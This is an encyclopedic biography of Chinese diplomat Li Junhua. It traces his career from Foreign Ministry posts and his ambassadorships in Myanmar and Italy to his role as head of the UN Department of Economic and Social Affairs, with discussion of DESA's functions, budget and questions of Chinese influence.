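# Li Junhua: career from Chinese diplomat to head of the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs

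## Early career and the embassy in Myanmar, 1985–2013

Li Junhua (born 1962) is a Chinese career diplomat who has headed the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) since 30 August 2022. DESA is the part of the UN Secretariat that supports governments' work on development. As its head, Li is an Under-Secretary-General, the UN's third-highest rank. Li previously worked for China's Foreign Ministry for 37 years, in Beijing and at posts in Bangkok, New York, Myanmar and Italy.

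As a Chinese diplomat, Li spoke for his government and on its instructions, so his public statements before 2022 are mainly evidence of China's position and only weak evidence of his personal convictions. UN officials answer to the Secretary-General, and Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids them to seek or take instructions from any government, including their own.

Governments deal with the UN through permanent missions, diplomatic offices each led by an ambassador called the permanent representative. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), an elected body of 54 member states, coordinates much of the UN's economic and social work. Since 2015 that work has centred on the 2030 Agenda, a plan UN members adopted that year with 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) to meet by 2030. China has also financed and built infrastructure abroad since 2013 under its own programme, the Belt and Road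 Initiative. The Chinese dam and pipelines that Li dealt with in Myanmar are older than the initiative, though Chinese diplomats later linked the dam to it.

### Posts to 2010

Li joined the Foreign Ministry in 1985. *Mr. Li Junhua of China*, the United Nations notice announcing his 2022 appointment, has the fullest list of his later posts.

| Years | Office | Rank or title |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1992 | Permanent mission to ESCAP, Bangkok | Assistant to the Permanent Representative |
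| 1992–1997 | Department of International Organizations and Conferences, Beijing | Third, then Second Secretary |
| 1997–2001 | Permanent mission to the UN, New York | Second, then First Secretary |
| 2001–2003 | Department of International Organizations and Conferences, Beijing | Division Director and Counsellor, for General Assembly and Security Council affairs |
| 2003–2008 | Permanent mission to the UN, New York | Minister Counsellor (Political) |
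| 2008–2010 | Department of International Organizations and Conferences, Beijing | Deputy Director General |

Li spent six years in a junior job working for the head of China's mission to the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), where governments of the region discuss trade, transport, statistics and similar matters. The Foreign Ministry's department in Beijing for the UN and other multilateral bodies in practice prepares the positions that China's missions present at meetings. From 1992 Li moved back and forth between the department and the missions.

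The secretary grades are the lower and middle ranks of a diplomatic service. Diplomats at these grades usually follow a few agenda items, attend negotiations over texts and report home. By 2001 Li was running the division that dealt with the General Assembly and the Security Council. Li's 2003 post in New York was senior, since a political minister counsellor supervises a mission's work on peace and security and represents the country when the ambassadors are away. In 2008 Li became one of the deputies to the head of the whole department.

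Li also studied at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, where he took a master's in international public policy. The UN does not give the year he earned it, so it is unclear which of these jobs came before it.

On 18 September 2006, during his 2003–2008 work in New York, Li spoke for China at a Security Council meeting on Sudan (United Nations, 2006, press release). The UN already had a peacekeeping mission in southern Sudan, helping to carry out a January 2005 peace agreement. On 31 August the Council had voted to extend that mission to Darfur, in the west, to take over from a struggling African Union force. It had invited the Sudanese government's consent, but the government refused. At the September meeting most members still pressed for the larger force. The British representative invoked the "responsibility to protect", the principle that outsiders have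 a right to intervene when a state fails to protect its own people.

Li told the Council that the southern mission had done well because it had the government's support, and that a Darfur mission should rest on the same principle. He backed renewing the southern mission's mandate, asked donors to pay what they had promised and called for continued help to the African Union troops. China has long held that peacekeeping requires the host state's consent, so the speech reveals little about Li personally. His position partly agreed with that of the UN envoy, Jan Pronk, who wanted a strong force in Darfur but told the same meeting that Khartoum would need incentives to consent, such as debt relief and trade.

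The other document, the record of the UN Security Council's *5827th meeting* (2008), lists Li as China's representative on 30 January 2008, when the Council discussed the Middle East, including the Palestinian question. Li was a minister counsellor, while Britain and Russia sent their permanent representatives. In the days before the meeting, the Council had failed to agree on a statement about the closure of Gaza and the rocket fire from it.

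### Ambassador to Myanmar and the Myitsone dam

At 48, Li had never been posted to an ordinary embassy. On 23 December 2010, President Hu Jintao appointed him to replace Ye Dabo as ambassador to Myanmar, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese President Hu Jintao Appoints New Ambassadors* (2010). Myanmar had held elections the month before, and in March 2011 its military junta gave way to a nominally civilian government under President Thein Sein, a former general.

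In *China's Strategic Misjudgement on Myanmar* (2012), Yun Sun, who was the International Crisis Group's China analyst in Beijing until 2011, identified three basic Chinese interests in the country: quiet on the shared border, business, and a route for oil and gas pipelines into Yunnan province that would let some Chinese imports bypass the Malacca Strait. By her figures, trade between the two countries grew by 52.3 per cent in 2010, to $4.4 billion, and about 54 per cent of China's investment in Myanmar went into hydropower. In May 2011 the two governments declared a "comprehensive strategic cooperative partnership". Beijing expected Myanmar to reciprocate years of diplomatic protection, above all by supporting China on the South China Sea within ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

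The largest Chinese investment was the Myitsone dam, a $3.6 billion hydropower project on the Irrawaddy River in Kachin State, in the north. Its lead investor was the state-owned China Power Investment Corporation (CPI). Radio Free Asia's *China, Suu Kyi Hold Rare Talks* (2011) put the dam's capacity at 3,600 megawatts, with 90 per cent of the power going to China, while a later news report, *Chinese investor assures transparency if Myanmar restarts dam project*, gave 6,000 megawatts. The later report also said that the public objected to flooding, deforestation and the displacement of 10,000 ethnic Kachin villagers. The Kachin Independence Army, an ethnic armed group that was fighting government troops from June 2011, also opposed the dam. According to Sun, the group publicly asked Beijing to referee its negotiations with the government, and Beijing refused.

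On 30 September 2011 Thein Sein suspended the project for the length of his term. DW's *Chinese investment* (2011) reported that CPI's president, Lu Qizhou, told China's state news agency he was "totally astonished" and warned of legal problems. A commentary from the Stimson Center, an American policy institute, described the company as taking a harder line than the government and talking of "immeasurable" losses. The Foreign Ministry did not discuss the dam's legitimacy in its statement of 1 October. It said that both sides had examined the project and that only matters arising from its implementation remained for "friendly consultation".

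Li himself commented three weeks after the suspension, in a written interview on 20 October that Xinhua published as *China, Myanmar to settle dam issue* (2011). He acknowledged that a joint project had met "twists and turns" and that the legal rights of a Chinese enterprise had been affected, but wrote that both sides were willing to settle the matter properly, through coordination and mutual respect. In the rest of the interview he offered reassurance, recalling more than a thousand years of exchange and the two peoples' "Paukphaw", or fraternal, friendship. He promised China's support for Myanmar in choosing its own path of development and in its national reconciliation and democratic process.

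In the published interview, Li did not demand that work resume or mention compensation or lawsuits. He was milder than the company, and milder than Premier Wen Jiabao, who told Myanmar's vice-president on 21 October, the day Xinhua published the interview, that Myanmar should "keep its promises". The difference in tone does not indicate a disagreement, since an ambassador has to go on working with the host government and is the natural person to deliver the softer part of a message. Hu Jintao had covered much the same ground in May, when he spoke of respect for Myanmar's development path and support for its economy and people's livelihoods. Li's reference to the company's rights echoed the Foreign Ministry, which had urged Myanmar to protect the legal rights of Chinese enterprises.

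### Whose misjudgement?

Sun argues more broadly that the suspension surprised Beijing because its policy community had misread Myanmar. Chinese analysts expected the new government to be the old junta in civilian dress. After Washington condemned the 2010 elections, they concluded that American engagement had failed. They also overestimated China's leverage and underestimated popular resentment of it, so they could not imagine that an isolated, sanctioned government would anger its main patron over a dam. According to Sun, Myanmar officials had asked China more than once to reconsider the project and reassess its environmental impact, but China dismissed the requests. Afterwards, Chinese analysts blamed the suspension on Myanmar's wish to please Washington and accused Western governments and NGOs of stirring up opposition.

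A week before the suspension, Myanmar's minister of electric power, Zaw Min, publicly said that the dam would go ahead, which would have misled a more sceptical observer too. But the warnings from Naypyidaw and the strength of local opposition were visible, and Sun's argument does not depend on anyone in Beijing having foreseen the exact decision.

It is harder to tell how much of this was Li's responsibility. Sun relied heavily on interviews with unnamed analysts and officials in Beijing, Kunming, Rangoon and Washington, which are good evidence of what those people expected but not of what the embassy reported home. The forecast that the elections would change nothing took shape before Li's appointment. The confidence about the dam lasted well into his first year, but it is not publicly known whether he shared it or warned against it. Sun also reports a claim, from interviews in Kunming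 in July 2011, that the Chinese government had mainly left the investor to deal with Myanmar's officials over the dam, and that the investor spent heavily on winning over senior figures. If this is right, the embassy had a secondary role in the issue until the project stopped.

The settlement Li had promised was not reached during his posting. Chinese analysts told Sun in January 2012 that Beijing had decided to recast the dam as a commercial matter between companies and to seek repayment only of money already spent, without punitive claims. RSIS's *Sino-Myanmar Ties* (2015), a commentary by Lu Guangsheng of Yunnan University, found the dispute still unresolved after four years, with China wanting to restart the dam and Myanmar avoiding the subject. Lu put Chinese investment in Myanmar at $8.3 billion in 2011, $4.6 billion in 2012 and $0.4 billion in 2013, but cautioned that these figures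 exclude money routed through Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. A Kachin church leader told The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news outlet, that a later ambassador, Hong Liang, was still pressing for the project in December 2018, by then arguing that the Belt and Road Initiative needed it.

### The meeting with Aung San Suu Kyi

On 8 December 2011 Li visited Aung San Suu Kyi, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who led Myanmar's democratic opposition, at her home in Rangoon (Yangon). The junta, which China had long supported, had kept her under house arrest for much of the previous two decades. According to the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, China had not dealt with the Burmese opposition at so high a level for over two decades. The last Chinese ambassador to see her before Li was Cheng Ruisheng, who met her twice during a posting that ended in 1991.

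The Foreign Ministry confirmed the meeting a week later, emphasizing that Suu Kyi had sought it. Its spokesman, Liu Weimin, declined to give the time or place. *Chinese ambassador met with Aung San Suu Kyi* (Zhu, 2011), a report for the state-run *Global Times*, cites Liu as saying that she had repeatedly asked for contact with China, and that the ambassador had agreed and "listened to her views". Suu Kyi's side gave the date and place. Her chief of staff, Khun Tha Myint, said the meeting lasted just over an hour, according to Shine's *High-level meeting with Suu Kyi*, and called the conversation "very cordial and friendly" in remarks that Radio Free Asia carried. Neither side disclosed what Li said or whether they discussed the dam.

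The timing suggests why Beijing accepted a request it had not previously acted on. Hillary Clinton had visited Myanmar at the start of the month, the first US secretary of state to do so in more than 50 years, and China feared losing influence there. As recently as July, Chinese analysts had described to Sun an American "obsession" with Myanmar's domestic politics, particularly Suu Kyi's situation, and were pleased that it was delaying a US rapprochement. By November the Foreign Ministry was publicly welcoming Myanmar's better relations with the West. Sun reads those statements as tactical, since China could not stop relations from improving and gained nothing by appearing resentful. Visiting the opposition leader fits the same reasoning, and it was also a sensible hedge because she might one day hold power. It is not known whether Li recommended the visit or only carried it out, but an ambassador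 is unlikely to have made it without Beijing's approval.

Li's successor, Yang Houlan, went further in this direction. In its introduction to an interview with Yang, The Irrawaddy wrote that arms and support for the generals no longer secured China's access to resources, and that Beijing now had to consider public opinion.

### When the posting ended

The UN dates Li's time in Myanmar to 2010–2012, and his next job, as director-general of his old department in Beijing, from 2013. Wikipedia's *List of ambassadors of China to Myanmar* says he stayed until March 2013. The list has at least one error, as it overstates Li's age by six years, but Yang's movements lend its date some support. An undated profile, *Yang Houlan (former Nepal Ambassador)*, says Yang was recalled from Kathmandu in January 2013 and assigned to Myanmar in March. *China envoy-designate Wu arrives*, a report in the Nepalese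 newspaper Republica, is dated Thursday 7 March, which fits the calendar of 2013. It says Yang left Nepal "a few weeks ago".

So Yang probably did not take over before March 2013. Li could still have left earlier, with a deputy running the embassy, since the same Wikipedia list shows a gap of about three months between Ye Dabo's departure and Li's appointment in 2010. China's Foreign Ministry announced the date Li's posting began, but no official Chinese date for its end has been found. The evidence shows only that it ended between 2012 and March 2013.

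## Running UN policy in Beijing and the embassy in Rome, 2013–2022

After Myanmar, Li returned to Beijing as director-general of the Department of International Organizations and Conferences, where he had already worked three times. He held the post until 2019. A director-general heads a single department and ranks below the minister, vice ministers and assistant ministers. The job usually involves approving routine instructions to missions, getting other ministries to agree on a position and leading delegations in talks between officials. Ministers and the Communist Party leadership decide the policy.

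A human rights dialogue with the EU in June 2024, after Li's time, shows how the ministry divides the work. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Shen Bo, then director-general, co-chaired the dialogue in Chongqing, while Miao Deyu, an assistant minister, stated China's policy to the EU side.

### The 2030 Agenda and the G20

When the United Nations appointed Li in 2022, it credited him with contributing to "numerous" meetings of ESCAP, the General Assembly and the Security Council, as well as to the G20 group of large economies, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and BRICS (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). The UN gave no dates and did not describe what he did at any of these meetings.

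Governments negotiated the 2030 Agenda in New York, mostly through their permanent missions, in talks chaired by the ambassadors of Kenya and Ireland (United Nations, *第六次全体会议*, 2015). The General Assembly's president said the talks ended on 2 August 2015, after nearly two years of preparation and negotiation (United Nations, *第一〇一次全体会议*, 2015). Li's department probably helped write the instructions for China's negotiators, since that is its normal work, but his own contribution is unknown.

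In April 2016, in a statement on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website, China told the UN that it had published a position paper on carrying out the Agenda. It also promised to present its experience that July at the High-level Political Forum, the yearly UN meeting where governments review progress on the goals. These were the government's actions, taken while Li was director-general.

China held the G20 presidency in 2016, and officials more senior than Li Junhua represented it publicly. Foreign Minister Wang briefed journalists on 26 May about what China wanted from the summit (Wang, *Strive to Achieve Ten Results from G20 Hangzhou Summit*, 2016). Vice Minister Li Baodong chaired the preparatory meeting of the leaders' representatives, or "sherpas", in Xiamen from 23 to 25 June. More than 300 people attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Third G20 Sherpa Meeting in 2016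 Lays Solid Foundation for Hangzhou Summit* (2016).

The leaders met in Hangzhou on 4 and 5 September and adopted a G20 action plan on the 2030 Agenda. Ten days later, on his government's instructions, China's UN ambassador, Liu Jieyi, had the plan and three other summit documents circulated at the UN (Liu (2016), in *2016年9月14日中国常驻联合国代表给秘书长的信*). A letter like Liu's would normally pass through the department Li ran, but the available evidence shows no closer link between Li and the summit.

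### Human rights talks with Washington and Brussels

In the same job, Li led the Chinese delegation in at least four rounds of human rights talks, two with the United States and two with the EU.

At the first, in Kunming on 30 and 31 July 2013, his counterpart was Uzra Zeya, the acting US assistant secretary of state for human rights. Zeya told reporters that the Americans raised restrictions on religion and speech, the treatment of Tibetans and Uyghurs, and individual prisoners such as the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo (Zeya 2013, *Uzra Zeya, Press Conference following U.S.-China Human Rights Dialogue, August 2, 2013*). The Chinese side gave information on some of the cases, but less than she had hoped for, and raised its own concerns about the United States. She declined to say how Li's team had responded to questions about particular prisoners.

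Li took questions in Brussels on 8 December 2014 at a joint press conference that the EU had insisted on. EUobserver reported that he said China was "confident of our own model". Human Rights Watch (2014), an advocacy group critical of Beijing, called his performance "predictable". By its account, Li said that developments in Hong Kong, where mass protests were under way, were "not human rights issues", and that others should consider a country's level of economic development when judging its compliance with international standards. His EU counterpart, Gerhard Sabathil, named three people whose cases the EU had raised: Liu, the Uyghur economist Ilham Tohti and the journalist Gao Yu.

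At the Washington round on 13 August 2015, Li and Tom Malinowski, the assistant secretary of state, held a full day of talks followed by a working dinner, according to Dui Hua, a group that works on behalf of prisoners in China. Li's team included people from the Supreme People's Court, the legislature, the police ministry and the religious and ethnic affairs agencies (China Daily, 2015), so he was answering for the conduct of institutions he had no authority over.

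He met reporters the next day. Malinowski wanted human rights to be prominent at the coming summit between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping. Li was open to the leaders discussing the subject but said it "should not dominate", according to an Associated Press report in the Macau Daily Times, *Beijing plays down US human rights concerns* (2015). He advised Washington against "megaphone diplomacy" and attributed its objections to a draft law on foreign NGOs to a misunderstanding.

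He also said that the Americans were exaggerating a crackdown on lawyers. The State Department counted more than 250 people rounded up, some of them still in custody, while Li counted about 20 lawyers detained and prosecuted. Both figures could be accurate, because Li's excluded people whom the police had questioned and released.

*34th EU-China Dialogue on Human Rights* (2015), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the last of the four rounds, held in Beijing on 30 November and 1 December 2015. The EU raised some 20 individual cases and objected to the continued detention of human rights lawyers and activists arrested that summer. The Chinese side asked about xenophobia, religious discrimination and the protection of migrants in Europe. The EU also acknowledged a decision to release Gao Yu on medical parole, though nothing shows that the dialogue caused it. Li's deputy, Liu Hua,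 led the Chinese delegation at another round, according to the EEAS.

These appearances show that the ministry trusted Li to answer hostile questions in front of foreign journalists. The wording was probably not his own, since Miao Deyu was still warning the EU against "megaphone diplomacy" in 2024.

### Rome and the Belt and Road

Li moved to Rome in 2019 as ambassador to Italy and San Marino. On 23 March, during a visit by Xi, Italy had signed a memorandum of understanding on the Belt and Road Initiative. It was the first G7 country to join, which alarmed other European governments and Washington (Dossi 2020, *Italy-China relations and the Belt and Road Initiative*). Li had no known part in the deal, but his task was to turn it into practical results. His first political meeting, while he was still ambassador-designate, was with Franco Manzato, an agriculture undersecretary who wanted easier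 access to the Chinese market for Italian food (PRP Channel).

Li discussed the agreement most fully in a June 2020 article for the *Global Times*, *BRI extends new chapter for cooperation*. He argued that the initiative could help both economies recover from the pandemic through coordinated policy, online trade and support for small Italian firms entering the Chinese market. He also promoted the "Health Silk Road", Xi's proposal for cooperation on public health. Li wrote of an "early harvest" but named no Belt and Road project in Italy.

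A month later, in his China Daily article *Strong foundation for the future* (2020), he did list results, including an agreement on Italian rice and beef exports, Chinese investment in the car industry of Emilia-Romagna and an online trade event that drew nearly 150 Italian companies. Countries outside the initiative also do these kinds of business with China.

The initiative did not come up when Li gave an interview to the left-wing newspaper il manifesto on 18 March 2021 (*China anticipates greater trade with Italy in tourism and the green economy*). Li said trade with Italy had passed $55 billion in 2020, a record, and pointed to the digital economy, health, tourism and winter sports as areas for growth. He spent more time on the investment agreement that China and the EU had just negotiated, which still needed the European Parliament's approval.

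### Medical aid in 2020

Early in the epidemic, Italy helped China. Li thanked the foreign minister, Luigi Di Maio, for Italy's care of Chinese patients, and Di Maio thanked him for China's cooperation in bringing Italians home from Wuhan (Italian Foreign Ministry's *Meeting of Foreign Minister Luigi Di Maio with the Ambassador in Rome*). Di Maio later said in an interview published by the Italian Foreign Ministry that Italy had also sent 40,000 masks to China.

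By March Italy was the worse hit of the two countries. Li was at Rome's Fiumicino airport on 12 March when the first Chinese medical team landed, and the next day he and Di Maio presented the doctors to the press. A team of 12 experts from Zhejiang province followed on 17 March with 30 respirators and 200,000 masks, according to *Chinese ambassador confident in Italy's anti-virus fight* (2020), a report by China's state broadcaster CGTN. The masks would have met Italy's needs for about an hour and a half, as the country then required 100 million a month (CGTN's *'Diplomacy saves lives'* (2020)). A third team came later.

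Larger quantities of supplies came through trade. Cristiani (2020), in *The Chinese Charm Offensive Towards Italy as the Coronavirus Crisis Deepens*, wrote that Beijing presented the supplies as donations when Italy had bought most of them. He also described a propaganda campaign in which a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman shared a fake video of Italians thanking China, and automated accounts produced almost half the posts under one pro-China hashtag. Cristiani places Li at the airport but does not connect him with the video or the accounts. Li's China Daily article gave a similar impression about the supplies, since he described gifts from the Chinese state, companies and citizens, including a Wuhan pupil's New Year money, and did not mention purchases.

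According to a commentary from Italy's Istituto Affari Internazionali, IAI (2020), China gave Italy prompt and direct support, which Italians appreciated. Germany and France had blocked exports of masks just when Italy was asking for them. In April, as governments began to argue over responsibility for the pandemic, Li complained that "political tricks" were hampering the international response (CGTN's *Political tricks hamper international virus control efforts, says China's ambassador to Italy* (2020)).

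### Disputes over Hong Kong

The embassy had begun quarrelling with Italian politicians within months of Li's arrival. On 28 November 2019, members of the right-wing Brothers of Italy and the Radical party hosted Joshua Wong, a leader of Hong Kong's democracy movement, by video link at the Senate. The embassy's spokesman called this "extremely wrong and irresponsible behavior" (China Daily, *Chinese embassy slams Italian politicians for giving platform to HK separatist*, 2019). Giorgia Meloni, who led Brothers of Italy, said she was "stunned by the arrogance and effrontery" of the embassy, according to ANSA's *Italian MPs 'irresponsible' with Wong* (2019).

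The reaction also lost China some goodwill in the Italian government. Di Maio had declined to comment on Hong Kong earlier that month, but he now said that China could not dictate what Italian institutions did, as ChinaMed's *The Mediterranean Region looks at China* (2019) recorded.

In July 2020 the embassy expressed "strong displeasure" when the League's leader, Matteo Salvini, protested outside its building against Hong Kong's new security law (ANSA, 2020). That October, after the visiting US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, warned Italy about Chinese technology in its 5G networks, the embassy told him to "quit his show as soon as possible". Formiche's *Italy, China's wolf warrior diplomat is back. Threatening Secretary Pompeo* counted all three episodes as Li's own "wolf warrior" diplomacy, a common name for China's combative style abroad.

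The statements came from the embassy or its spokesman, and it is unclear how far Li shaped them, though Formiche is right that an ambassador answers for what his embassy publishes. In Wong's case, the Foreign Ministry in Beijing had already set out the official position on 11 November, when it protested against an Italian foundation's invitation to him (ANSA (2019)). Li did defend the policy in his own name in the il manifesto interview. He said that Hong Kong's electoral system had "flaws and holes" which "anti-China disruptors" exploited, and that no country would leave local government to people who did not respect the nation.

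### The summons of 24 March 2021

The most serious dispute of Li's time in Rome began on 22 March 2021, when the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and one entity over abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. The United States, Britain and Canada acted with the EU. Rights groups say China has held at least a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang. China denies abuse and describes its measures as training and work programmes to counter extremism.

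China retaliated within hours by blacklisting ten Europeans, including members of parliaments, as well as two EU bodies and two think tanks (Adnkronos). That night, Vice Foreign Minister Qin Gang summoned the EU's ambassador in Beijing to protest and give notice of the countermeasures, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *A Responsible Official of the Foreign Ministry Summons Head of the EU* (2021). Italy, France, Germany and other EU states then summoned China's ambassadors.

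Marina Sereni, Italy's vice minister of foreign affairs, received Li on 24 March. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Vice Minister Marina Sereni calls the Chinese Ambassador to Italy, Li Junhua* (2021), she told him that Italy supported the EU's measures and rejected China's as "unacceptable" because they violated freedom of expression, speech, thought and opinion. She expressed solidarity with the parliamentarians, academics, think tanks and officials on the Chinese list, and said she hoped for continued "open, frank dialogue" between China and the EU. Four months earlier, at a conference that Li attended, Sereni had called cooperation between Rome and Beijing "intense in all sectors" (Italian Foreign Ministry's *Vice Minister Sereni speaks at the Convention to mark 50 years* (2020)).

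The Italian ministry did not report Li's answer. CGTN's *Chinese Embassy in Italy lodges stern representations over EU sanctions* (2021) did, but it left out Sereni's message and Italy's summons, and presented Li as the one protesting. According to the article, Li said that the EU had worsened relations when both sides should be concentrating on the pandemic and the recovery, and urged it to "rectify its actions".

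The same day, Li had a scheduled meeting with the foreign affairs committee of the lower house of parliament, where he spoke more freely. According to The New Arab's *China envoy invites Italian MPs to Xinjiang*, he said that China had been "forced to react" and asked whether a relationship in which only the EU could impose sanctions would be fair and equal. He invited the members to visit Xinjiang, on a trip the embassy would arrange, and "understand whether there is really a genocide". EU delegates who went in 2019 had said that the people they met seemed to speak from a script, and another EU trip had stalled in the same month as Li's invitation.

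A summoned ambassador delivers his government's reply, so Li's words to Sereni reveal as little about his own views as his earlier statements for China. His colleagues gave much the same answers. In Berlin the day before, Ambassador Wu Ken had said that the European side provoked the dispute and that China "must respond" (South China Morning Post's *China-EU relations*). Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that the envoys "have all expressed China's solemn position" (China Daily, 2021). The invitation to Xinjiang was also standard, as China had been making the same offer to foreign diplomats since 2019.

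The quarrel damaged the investment agreement that Li had praised six days earlier. The European Parliament had to approve the agreement, but China had now blacklisted some members of the Parliament, and in May it froze its work on the deal.

### San Marino and the end of the posting

Li had gentler duties in San Marino, a republic of some 34,000 people inside Italy. In May 2021 he spoke at a public ceremony there for the 50th anniversary of its relations with China (Li (2021), in *Indirizzo di saluto dal Amb.Li Junhua in occasione dell'Udienza Pubblica*). He quoted an old Chinese poem about distant friends who feel close, and presented the friendship between the two very unequal states as a model of mutual respect.

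Li left Rome in 2022 for the UN. His successor, Jia Guide, had also been running a Foreign Ministry department in Beijing. Meloni was prime minister by the time Italy approved Jia's appointment. Decode39's *Meet Jia Guide, the new Chinese ambassador in Rome* predicted that she would abandon the Belt and Road memorandum, which she did in December 2023.

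## The 2022 appointment and what the office does

On 25 July 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced that Li, then ambassador in Rome, would be the next head of DESA. Member states did not vote on the choice, because under the UN Charter the Secretary-General appoints the staff, including the Under-Secretaries-General who run departments. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General must treat efficiency, competence and integrity as the "paramount consideration" and should recruit from as wide a range of countries as possible.

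By custom, though, large powers hold particular posts. In *China's Expanding Engagement with the United Nations Development Pillar*, a study for Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Baumann, Haug and Weinlich (2022) pointed out that Americans had run the UN's political department and Britons its humanitarian office since 2007, and French nationals had run its peacekeeping department since 1997. Governments usually propose their candidates in private. A Secretary-General needs the goodwill of the Security Council's permanent members, so has little reason to give one country's customary post to another.

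China customarily holds the top post at DESA. Sha Zukang headed the department from 2007 to 2012, Wu Hongbo from 2012 to 2017 and Liu Zhenmin from 2017 to 2022, so Li is the fourth Chinese diplomat in a row to lead it. Baumann and colleagues observed that such a run is not unique, since all eight heads of UNICEF up to 2022 were American. China held few other senior posts. An internal UN list from February 2022 showed four Chinese nationals and 23 Americans among the organisation's senior staff.

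Liu had been a vice minister of foreign affairs just before he joined the UN, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *PRC Representation in International Organizations* (2022). Li had never reached that rank, but he had spent nine years at China's mission in New York and knew the UN's committees first-hand.

Li took over on 30 August, according to UN DESA. Some UN biographies, including one from the UN Global Compact, date his service from 25 July, the day of the announcement. The August date better marks the start of his work, since Liu stayed until the end of the summer.

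### The department's functions

DESA is a department of the Secretariat, so Li reports to the Secretary-General, and his department works on tasks that member states have set. The World Health Organization and the other specialised agencies, by contrast, have their own members and governing bodies. Schaefer (2019) noted in *How the U.S. Should Address Rising Chinese Influence at the United Nations* that the head of DESA ranks below the heads of these agencies.

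Much of that work is supporting meetings. DESA staff write background reports, help plan sessions and advise the ambassadors who chair them. They do this for the High-level Political Forum, ECOSOC and its subsidiary bodies, and two committees of the General Assembly. The Second Committee deals with economic and financial questions, and the Third with social questions and human rights. Governments write the resolutions, and by an unwritten rule developing countries initiate almost all of those in the Second Committee.

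The department also collects statistics and analyses policy. It supports the worldwide system for producing comparable national data and publishes regular reports on the world economy, development finance and the SDGs. Governments do not negotiate these reports sentence by sentence, so the head of DESA has more freedom to decide what to emphasise in them than in the committees.

A third kind of work is helping governments directly, which the UN calls capacity development. DESA trains officials and advises ministries on subjects such as statistics and public administration, often through workshops.

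Li has two other roles that depend more on persuasion. He convenes the Executive Committee on Economic and Social Affairs, which brings together UN bodies working in this field. He can call their heads to a meeting and propose common positions, but they do not report to him. He also advises the Secretary-General on development, including climate change, internet governance and financing for development. This advice is mostly private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether it changed a decision.

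### From DESA's report to the governments' declaration

DESA has the most influence at the beginning of the yearly review of the 2030 Agenda and the least at the end, as in 2025.

Governments have agreed on a list of more than 230 indicators for the SDGs, and national statistical offices and international agencies supply the figures. DESA's statisticians compile them into a progress report for the Secretary-General and a public version, the *Sustainable Development Goals Report*. In July 2025 the public report found that about a third of the targets that could be assessed were on track or making moderate progress, while 18 per cent had gone backwards. The department had to use the agreed indicators and the data it received, but it chose which results to put first and how to explain them.

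The High-level Political Forum then met in New York under the president of ECOSOC, an ambassador whom the members elect. DESA helped prepare the programme, the background notes and the lists of possible speakers, work that gives a department head some say over which subjects and speakers get attention. Countries also presented "voluntary national reviews" of their progress. DESA offers guidance and workshops for these, but each government writes its own review, and the department has no power to grade or correct it.

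Governments alone decided on the ministerial declaration. Two ambassadors led the negotiations, and the member states adopted the result by 154 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. Li had no vote and could not have blocked or amended the text. Such declarations are not legally binding, so governments also decide what to do about them at home.

Much of DESA's output feeds into negotiations in which diplomats argue over single words, so Baumann and colleagues thought that a head of the department who tried to slip favoured phrases into UN texts would probably fail.

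### Budget and staff

In 2025 DESA had $106.6 million and 499 posts from the UN's regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory contributions. Guterres first proposed roughly the same for 2026. In September 2025, as part of his UN80 reform programme, he lowered the proposal to $86.3 million and 392 posts, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). That was 19 per cent less money and about a fifth fewer posts than in 2025.

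The plan abolished 96 posts, including two of the nine at the highest director grade, and moved 14 administrative posts to another department. Staff posts account for about 86 per cent of the reduced budget, so savings on this scale had to come mainly from cutting jobs. DESA expected to produce fewer reports, publish some data late and hold more of its workshops online.

The UN's budget advisory committee supported the revised figures with minor changes, including a small cut to DESA's non-staff spending (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80*, 2025). In December 2025 the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for the whole organisation, largely following Guterres's proposal (Mishra, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*, 2025). DESA's share for 2026 is therefore probably close to $86 million,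 or about 2.5 per cent of the total. DESA also receives voluntary contributions from governments and other donors.

Member states also review how the department plans to use the money. The UN Committee for Programme and Coordination's *Draft report* (2025) records that delegates discussed DESA's 2026 plan on 13 May 2025, months before the Assembly settled the budget.

### Does China use the post for its own policy?

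Critics of China's hold on DESA say that Chinese nationals have used the office to serve Beijing, above all by lending the UN's name to the Belt and Road Initiative. Their best evidence of partiality comes from one of Li's predecessors and is unrelated to infrastructure.

After leaving the UN, Wu Hongbo said on Chinese television that Chinese officials there "will undoubtedly defend our country's interests" when national sovereignty and security are at stake. Schaefer, a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, dates the interview to 2019, other accounts to 2018. According to Schaefer, Wu first acknowledged that UN staff may not take instructions from governments, then described ordering UN security to remove a "Xinjiang separatist" from a seminar and using his higher rank to intimidate a colleague who objected on free speech grounds.

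Wu was probably talking about Dolkun Isa, the president of the World Uyghur Congress. In April 2017, while Wu headed DESA, guards expelled Isa from a UN forum on indigenous issues without explanation, although he had accreditation. The International Service for Human Rights, a non-governmental organisation that supports human rights defenders, describes the expulsion in its 2021 briefing *China and the UN Economic and Social Council*. Wu's account is strong evidence because he volunteered it and spoke with approval. It shows that he used his authority as head of DESA for what he regarded as China's security, but it does not establish that Beijing told him to.

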